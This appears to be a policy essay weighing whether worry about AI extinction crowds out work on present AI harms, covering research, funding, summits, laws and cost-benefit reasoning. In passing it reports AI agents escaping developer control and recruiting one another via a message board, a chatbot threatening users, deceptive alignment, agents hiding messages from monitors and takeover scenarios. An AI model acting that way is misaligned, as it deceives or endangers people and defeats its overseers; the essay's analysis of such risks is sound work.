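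Google searches are a rough measure of public attention. After media coverage of extinction risk from AI surged in spring 2023, people searched for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more than before. Searches for most critics of AI's present harms, and for the organisations they work for, held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most other effects were close to zero. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and many searches for "copyright" are unrelated to AI.

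Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during those months. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all saw sudden jumps around that time. Reporters covering a doomsday warning often want a sceptic to quote, so the warnings may have given these critics a larger audience. But follower counts and searches only measure interest in people and phrases, and a critic's popularity does not by itself help people who have been harmed, such as wrongly accused benefit claimants. The available data show no sign that coverage of present harms shrank, but they are too indirect to rule it out.

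### Research and money

Academic research on present harms and academic research on catastrophe are separate enough that either could grow without much affecting the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. They found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. They classed 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged", meaning the paper neither discusses the other field's positions in depth nor combines the two fields' concerns.

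Many of these papers are about technical subjects to which the dispute has little relevance, such as keeping a classifier accurate when its data change, so leaving it out is not necessarily a snub. Only 32 papers reject the other field's framing outright, and the percentages imply that about 26 of those are ethics papers. Although newspapers covered the dispute heavily in 2023, these 32 papers make up less than 1% of this literature.

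A language model made these classifications. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked several hundred by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, which makes the check less independent. The broad pattern is so lopsided that classification errors would not change it much, but the counts of rare types of paper could easily be wrong.

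Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, safety or ethics, and that 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the camps. However, they classified papers and authors by keywords, and under that classification about half of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects, so the camps are less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

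The same data include 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so the two fields are about equally represented at these conferences. Neither study can show how many ethics papers there would have been if nobody had worried about extinction. The two fields rarely share authors, but they may still compete for the same grants.

Funding records from 2023 don't show the critics losing funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's annual support for Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and in October 2025 a similar coalition called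 Humanity AI promised $500 million over five years.

These figures come from a few friendly funders and well-known recipients, and foundations can take more than a few months to change what they fund. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the worst fears of 2023. Much of the private money for catastrophe research has come from Open Philanthropy, which took up the subject in the mid-2010s. It might otherwise have spent the money on global health or animal welfare, in which case ethics researchers lost nothing.

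Critics have a better example in public funding. In February 2025 the British government changed the name of its best-funded AI research body from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government justified the change by citing national security and crime as well as catastrophe, and the new remit included a present harm, the use of AI to make child abuse imagery. Across research as a whole, the evidence suggests that concern about catastrophe doesn't generally crowd out work on present harms, but individual institutions have chosen to exclude some of those harms.

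### Summits and official agendas

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the documented consequences of AI and the risks that leading governments discuss. Their examples are the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on principles for advanced AI. In their view, both prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety.

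Their study reviews 167 papers and sorts the harms in them into 14 categories, which makes it a useful catalogue of what governments could have discussed. It doesn't measure this gap, because it has no count of what governments did discuss.

At the British summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. This count supports the critics' claim that concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harms. The organisers said that existing international processes and national laws were better suited to bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable division of labour if those processes and laws do address those problems. The critics' claim is weaker for the G7, whose code of conduct for developers lists bias, discrimination and privacy among the risks to reduce.

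The gap also changed. At the next big summits, in Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, governments' main focus moved from catastrophe to investment, access and economic benefits, rather than to discrimination.

### What legislators passed

Laws are a stricter test than summits, because legislators have limited time and the results are on record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first major American policy after the extinction statement, covered both kinds of harm. It required reports on the most powerful models and addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that hypothetical harms were distracting legislators, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order, including both kinds of protection, in January 2025.

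The table sorts some of the main provisions since then by the harm they mostly address.

| Provision | Main target | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: bans on social scoring and on scraping faces for recognition databases | Present | February 2025 |
| EU: risk assessments for the most capable models | Projected | August 2025 |
| EU: duties for AI used in hiring, benefits and policing | Present | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
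| EU: ban on AI-generated intimate and child abuse imagery | Present | December 2026 |
| California: safety plans and incident reports from developers of the largest models (SB 53) | Projected | January 2026 |
| California: suicide protocols for companion chatbots (SB 243) | Present | January 2026 |
| New York: suicide protocols for companion chatbots | Present | November 2025 |
| New York: safety plans and incident reports (RAISE Act) | Projected | January 2027 |
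| Illinois: ban on discriminatory use of AI in employment | Present | January 2026 |
| Illinois: ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional | Present | August 2025 |

Seven of these ten provisions address harms already on record. The count doesn't measure how strong each law is, but it doesn't fit the idea that legislators have been too preoccupied with extinction to address other harms. The categories also overlap. SB 53 requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including those in which a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone, and since the break-ins of 2026 such a rule no longer concerns only projected harms.

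The European delay is the best evidence for the distraction argument. Since August 2025, companies that build the most capable models have had to assess risks such as loss of control. But under amendments that took effect in July 2026, people who apply for jobs or benefits will wait 16 months longer for protection against the kinds of faults described in the Dutch and American cases.

But the European Commission justified the delay by arguing that technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed relief from the cost of compliance, and industry had lobbied hard for more time. None of these reasons depended on fear of extinction. The same amendments added the ban on intimate imagery, so concern about one present harm led to a new prohibition while protection from others was postponed.

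California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed and vetoed bills on both kinds of harm. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, and signed several bills against deepfakes. A year later he signed SB 53. Two weeks after that, on the same day, he signed the chatbot law and vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Both vetoed bills would have imposed heavier duties on business than the ones he signed, so the burden on business seems to explain his choices better than competition between the two kinds of harm.

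### Whether companies use catastrophe as cover

A last version of the argument holds that AI companies warn of extinction out of self-interest. On this view, the warnings advertise their products by making them sound powerful. They also let executives pose as responsible experts and lead governments to write rules for imaginary future systems instead of the ones on sale. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) splits this argument into separate claims about hype, executives' influence, the companies' framing of the debate and the content of legislation, so that each can be tested.

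They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains the rise more simply, since investors could see millions of people using it. On influence, they point out that many academics and others without the executives' financial interests also signed the extinction statement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he is not neutral in this dispute, but both points are easy to check.

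The critics have better evidence about how companies have behaved towards regulators. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, a rule that established companies could afford more easily than newcomers. Later that month he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. The extinction statement, which he signed, came out six days later. In June, Time published documents in which OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk by default. This is the pattern the critics describe, although a company can sincerely fear a future model and still want lighter rules for its current ones.

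In a more recent example, Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen have put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation. Yet Brockman and Altman also proposed the industry-wide rule on safeguards. Brockman's spending and his proposal seem to conflict, unless he wants a rule that the industry helps to write.

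However, if fear of catastrophe served the industry's interests, we would expect the industry to welcome laws based on it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Some companies also find it useful to dismiss the danger. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who argued that speculation about the future distracts from current problems. He made the critics' argument on behalf of a company that existing rules on privacy and misinformation affect more than most. OpenAI's warnings in 2026 accompanied paused training runs and a cancelled release, which makes it less likely that they were just advertising.

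The public may not be easy to manipulate in this way either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development.

Companies have clearly tried to shape regulation in their favour, and at least one warned of catastrophe while resisting rules for products it already sold. The evidence doesn't establish that it warned of catastrophe to avoid those rules. Nobody has yet investigated an AI company's lobbying with powers like those of the Robodebt commission.

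## Arguments for putting present harms first, and the replies

Even if worry about catastrophe took nothing away from work on present harms, a government with $100 million to spend on AI would still have to decide how to spend it. Suppose faulty systems will go on denying people benefits and treatment, and there is also some chance of a loss of control that kills billions. People who would start with present harms argue that these harms are certain, that justice requires addressing them first, that work on them makes faster progress, and that there will be later chances to stop a catastrophe.

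### Certainty

The argument from certainty has three premises:

1. AI is already harming people, and investigators can identify many of them.
2. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe will ever have any victims.
3. Preventing a certain harm should come before preventing a conjectured one.

Richards and colleagues argue that the foremost concern should be suffering that we know existing and imminent technologies can cause. They add that unknowns multiply so quickly in longer forecasts that planning around them is impractical.

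AI has identifiable victims, such as the Australian students whom Robodebt wrongly billed, but they need compensation because prevention comes too late for them. Money for prevention would protect the people whom the next such scheme would bill, and they can't be identified yet any more than the victims of a future catastrophe can. The difference is probability, since another unfair scheme is almost certain. Preferring certain harms therefore means always putting the more likely harm first, however small it is.

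Hardly anyone follows that rule. Price borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments check many people for heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. In both, the evidence required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and ignoring a real threat to everyone alive would be about the worst mistake possible. But taking a danger seriously on limited evidence doesn't justify spending most of the budget on it, just as hospitals give everyone with chest pain a quick test but operate on only a few of them.

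### Justice

Present harms fall largely on people with little power to avoid or challenge them, such as benefit claimants, and many of these harms violate basic rights. This argument from justice doesn't depend on probabilities. Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. They appeal to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought every person has a dignity that nobody may trade against other goods. In their view, moral worth doesn't add up to a quantity that can "swamp current duties".

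This is a very good argument for redress. A government that unlawfully took money from a student can't keep it just because the money would do more good in safety research. The argument is weaker when applied to dividing a budget for prevention. A foundation that pays for research on controlling AI agents instead of an audit of hospital software hasn't violated any patient's rights, although a government that did the same might be neglecting a duty to protect its citizens.

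Rights also apply to catastrophic risks. A company that exposes eight billion people to a risk of death without asking them arguably wrongs them all, and most of them have no more influence over the company than a benefit claimant has over a ministry. Müller and Spielkamp want robust guardrails for an uncertain future as well as action on today's harms. Their principle rules out sacrificing present victims for a large expected gain, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on each problem.

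A list of documented harms also doesn't reliably show who has the strongest claim to attention. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that most AI researchers are English-speaking men from a few countries. Western research on fairness often concentrates on race and gender. In India, which has 22 official languages, caste and religion matter too, so researchers may overlook some of the people with the least power.

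### Progress that people can measure

Work on present harms produces feedback. When the manufacturer of the American health-care algorithm and outside researchers changed what it predicted, they could measure how much of the bias disappeared. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a year of safety research prevented. If money achieves more where people can see and correct their mistakes, work on present harms should be funded first. Richards and colleagues apply this reasoning to manipulation, arguing that teaching people to recognise AI scams helps now, whereas predicting how a superintelligence would manipulate people suggests no concrete measures.

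The contrast was sharper in 2023 than it is today. Since the break-ins of 2026, researchers have been able to rerun real failures with newer models. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, newer models took severely harmful actions much less often. This is useful feedback, but it doesn't show that the risk of a catastrophe fell in proportion.

Measurable progress can also be a poor guide to present harms. According to Casper and colleagues, language models are fairly easy to train not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, because such statements are easy to spot. The same models still describe groups in subtly different ways. A funder who paid only for measurable progress would keep funding the easier part of the problem.

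Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can cause a catastrophe only through familiar human failings, such as carelessness, greed or weak regulation. Society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios.

They reply that several groups of researchers might each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. If a defender calls that combination careless too, then every technological accident counts as human failing and the claim is no longer informative. They also argue that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, careful staff at OpenAI would still have had to know that agents might set up a message board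 and recruit one another, and general advice to be careful doesn't include that.

### Later chances to intervene

Richards and colleagues also argue that a catastrophe would have to pass several checkpoints at which people could stop it. One species has driven another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting it or by changing its environment, they write, and AI as it stands does none of these. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument with five checkpoints:

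1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
3. They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI himself, though mainly from misuse.

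Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence would by definition far exceed people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money by trading, break into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint. But stopping it there requires people to recognise in advance that the system will be dangerous, and competitors to agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter proposed.

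The reply about the last four checkpoints is partly true by definition, since no countermeasure works against an opponent that can defeat every countermeasure. Less capable systems will probably come first, and people can stop those, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But its staff had missed the early signs, and when OpenAI later paused training, its competitors had no obligation to stop. Checkpoints are useful only if someone is watching and has the authority to intervene, which costs money now. The checkpoint argument therefore supports paying for monitoring more than it supports postponing work on catastrophic risks.

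Some safety work may also take longer than the warning period. If a method for controlling advanced AI takes ten years to develop and clear evidence of danger arrives four years before the danger itself, the research has to begin six years before that evidence. With twelve years' warning, the research could wait for the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments commissioned at the 2023 British summit, makes this point about loss of control. It says only that waiting might not leave enough time if AI advances extremely fast and *deceptive alignment* (models behaving well during training while pursuing other aims) is common.

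### Size and irreversibility

The best-known reply to all these arguments is about the size of the loss. *Challenger* had a crew of seven, as Price notes, while an existential catastrophe would threaten eight billion people and the future of the biosphere. Extinction would also be permanent and leave nobody to compensate, whereas Australia could cancel illegitimate debts and pay compensation.

Richards and colleagues answer that society doesn't treat every threat of extinction as urgent. A large asteroid could wipe us out, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact, because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

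That comparison supports their opponents more than it supports them. Astronomers have searched for large asteroids near the Earth for decades and have found most of them. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether it could change the asteroid's path. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. He puts the chance from AI at one in ten, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022). Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is thousands of times higher than his figure for asteroids. Those AI estimates may be badly wrong, but nobody has measured the danger from AI, whereas scientists had measured the danger from asteroids before governments gave it a low priority.

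### An example with invented numbers

Knowing which problem is larger isn't enough to decide how to spend $100 million, because the money may do very little about that problem. For example, one programme costing that much might audit hospital algorithms and prevent 1,000 deaths, while another might fund research on keeping AI agents under control.

Let p be the chance, without the research, of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, and let r be the fraction of that chance that the research removes. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

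8,000,000,000 × p × r.

If p is 1% and r is one in 10,000, the research prevents 8,000 deaths on average, eight times as many as the audits. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Research removes 1/10,000 of it | Research removes 1/100,000 of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 80 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 800 |
| 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 |

The audits do better in three of the six cases, and the research in the other three. The two are equal when p × r is one in eight million. Tractability matters as much as probability, because dividing r by ten has the same effect as dividing p by ten. If the hospital audits prevented 10,000 deaths instead of 1,000, they would do better in five of the six cases.

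Real forecasts don't resolve this. If the research removes 1/100,000 of the risk, it prevents about 300 deaths under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which makes the audits the better choice, but 2,400 under the AI experts' estimate of 3%, which favors the research. No survey or measurement of r exists, and r could be negative if better control encouraged companies to release more dangerous agents. Suppose p is 1%, and the research has a 55% chance of removing 1/10,000 of the risk and a 45% chance of adding the same amount. It would then prevent an expected 800 deaths, compared with 8,000 if the reduction were certain, and the audits would again be the better choice.

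The calculation compares one more grant for each problem, so it doesn't imply that the problem that comes out ahead should get all the money. Later grants usually achieve less because the best projects get money first. If each further $100 million for control research achieved half as much as the one before, the first four grants would prevent 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 deaths. A funder with $500 million would then make three grants to control research, followed by one to each programme.

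Counting only deaths also leaves out most of the harms that the argument from justice is about, such as wrongful arrests and unlawful debts. Müller and Spielkamp object to cost-benefit analysis in general for this reason. A government could meet part of their objection by first paying victims what it owes them and using cost-benefit analysis only for the rest of the budget.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

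The example counts only people who are alive now. Müller and Spielkamp define *longtermism* as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If a catastrophe also prevented 1,000 future lives for every person alive today, every figure in the table would be about 1,000 times larger. The smallest would be about 80,000, so control research would take priority in every case. With an unlimited number of future people, any probability above zero would be enough to give it priority.

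Richards and colleagues compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that everyone should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Philosophers have a similar puzzle called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the promised reward until its expected value exceeds the value of your wallet. A decision rule that makes you hand over the wallet is faulty, because anyone can promise a large enough reward.

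Price accepts that this concern is reasonable, but replies that it doesn't apply here because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. He is right about the chance of a disaster, but a funder has to consider how much a grant changes that chance, and in the example a 1% risk falls by only one in a million.

One grant may barely change the risk, but if 1,000 grants each removed 1/10,000 of the original risk, together they would reduce it from 1% to 0.9%. That would cost $100 billion, but a one-in-a-thousand change in the risk of everyone's death is well within the range that safety regulators ordinarily care about. The objection therefore defeats arguments that need infinite stakes or a probability with no evidence behind it, but not an argument based on people now alive and a 1% risk. Someone making that argument still has to defend the 1% and show that the grants would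 work.

Richards and colleagues also argue that researchers who really found extinction plausible should want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. Most would oppose such measures, which Richards and colleagues take as a sign that these researchers don't believe the argument for extinction risk. But a risk can be large enough to justify $100 million of research without being large enough to justify giving up every benefit of AI.

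### Acting early or late

Governments often have to decide before good numbers are available. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this the *evidence dilemma*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, quotes its explanation that acting early on limited evidence may produce ineffective or unnecessary measures, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or even make it too late to prevent the harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

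The dilemma is most acute for projected harms, but waiting has been costly for present ones too, as the victims of Robodebt found.

The 2026 edition also concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects, and leaves such broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Narrowing the scope is a sensible way to keep the report manageable, and the report still covers some present harms, such as scams and fabricated intimate images. But a minister who read only this report would learn little about wrongful benefit decisions.

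One way to handle the dilemma is to sort risks by how long they can wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends preparing for some severe harms now, without waiting for conclusive evidence, and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities they require. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded. The plan depends on safety research speeding up along with AI, so that researchers foresee the deferred risks before they cause harm.

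### How much evidence a rule needs

Researchers have also argued over how much evidence regulation requires. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" measures. They proposed four milestones: classifying risks, studying how much AI adds to each one, classifying possible policies, and making a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

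Casper and colleagues answered in 2025 that nobody would disagree with these milestones, but that they are too vague to act on. They also argue that existing evidence is a biased sample. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from the failure. Companies that future rules would affect also do or fund much of the research. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed industry affiliations, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note later added to the article disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them.

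They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the two cases differ in the strength of the evidence. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, whereas the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is weak.

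Opponents of regulation also demand proof of present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. The audits of hospital and hiring systems are evidence of it, but he could always ask for more. Dismissing catastrophe for lack of proof may help people who would dismiss discrimination for the same reason.

The two groups disagree less than the exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for evaluations, monitoring and incident reports, although they didn't specify what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. They are right about disclosure, because requiring companies to report incidents commits a government to little, and if the danger is imaginary, the reports will help to show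 it. The higher standard makes more sense for a ban or a licensing system, which would be costly and hard to undo.

### Catastrophe through accumulation

Some researchers think present harms can lead to catastrophe, so they reject the choice between the two. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, from an *accumulative* one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

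She illustrates this with a story, set in 2040, about a catastrophe that no single AI system causes. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated media have made people unsure what to believe, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

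Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, so it isn't evidence that such disruption becomes permanent. Her scenario also depends on a long sequence of events without giving their probabilities, a weakness it shares with the takeover scenarios. Still, it gives regulators a practical reason to watch how failures in banks, power grids and news media affect one another, alongside the central oversight of advanced AI that she recommends for decisive risks.

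Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim. They use Ord's idea of an *existential risk factor*, something that may not threaten humanity directly but makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle. A war between great powers is the usual example. They trace several paths from existing AI:

- Recommendation systems that spread false claims can weaken the response to a pandemic or to climate change.
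- A race between states to develop AI can divert effort from safety and increase the risk of nuclear war.
- Surveillance can help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

Their diagram links tension between states to five of the six sources of risk they consider, so they suggest giving it particular attention. They have no estimates of how strong the links are, and they call such comparisons "speculative at best".

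Both accounts add weight to some present harms but little to others. Reducing disinformation might help in a future pandemic. Robert Williams deserved to be cleared of a theft he didn't commit, even though clearing him has almost no effect on humanity's survival. Someone who ranked present harms only by their contribution to existential risk would neglect many of the people the argument from justice is meant to protect.

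### Resilience and a joint agenda

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar policy from the opposite starting point. They distrust estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, so their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage however likely a catastrophe is. Better computer security, for example, protects a hospital from criminals as well as from a runaway AI agent. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of those companies could then affect everyone.

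Resilience avoids the argument about p, but a government still has to decide whether to spend first on protecting hospitals, elections or laboratories, and that depends on which harms it expects. Resilience is also less useful against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed improving the discussion by distinguishing the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of risk, meaning the arguments about who benefits when people worry about it. Meta's interests, for example, were a good reason to check Nick Clegg's version of the distraction argument but didn't make it wrong. Sætra and Danaher warn that if the two camps can't discuss both kinds of risk, society may manage neither. Price cites them in support of a coordinated approach, which he thinks would waste less money than separate specialisms.

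### Shared remedies and separate budgets

Several measures would address both present and projected harms. If companies had to report serious failures to an investigator with legal powers, that investigator could examine both a wrongly calculated debt and an AI agent that escaped from a test. Auditors with access to training data and internal records could look for discrimination and for rewards that encourage cheating. Richards and colleagues, who don't want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, still support research on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without anyone intending it. They also expect general agreement that autonomous AI should have no part in the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

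Other measures help with one problem but do nothing for the other or make it worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on openly releasing AI models and training data, which might stop a dangerous model from spreading but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. They conclude that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. Yet their example suggests that putting known harms first could also impair work on existential risk, because a rule requiring open release for transparency would make dangerous models available to everyone.

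Present and projected harms can also require different technical work. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased and abusive material from training data is a natural priority for someone worried about current harms, but would achieve nothing on some views of existential risk. Legal thresholds have a similar problem, because rules that apply only to the largest models don't cover simpler systems such as the hospital algorithm and Robodebt.

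Even a shared investigator's office would have to hire different people for the two jobs. Someone who examines wrongful debts has to know benefits law and how to find claimants who never complained. Someone who tests whether agents can hide messages from their monitors needs expensive computing time and access to unreleased models. If the office can afford only one of them, its choice will depend on its own estimates of p, r and the number of people an audit would help.
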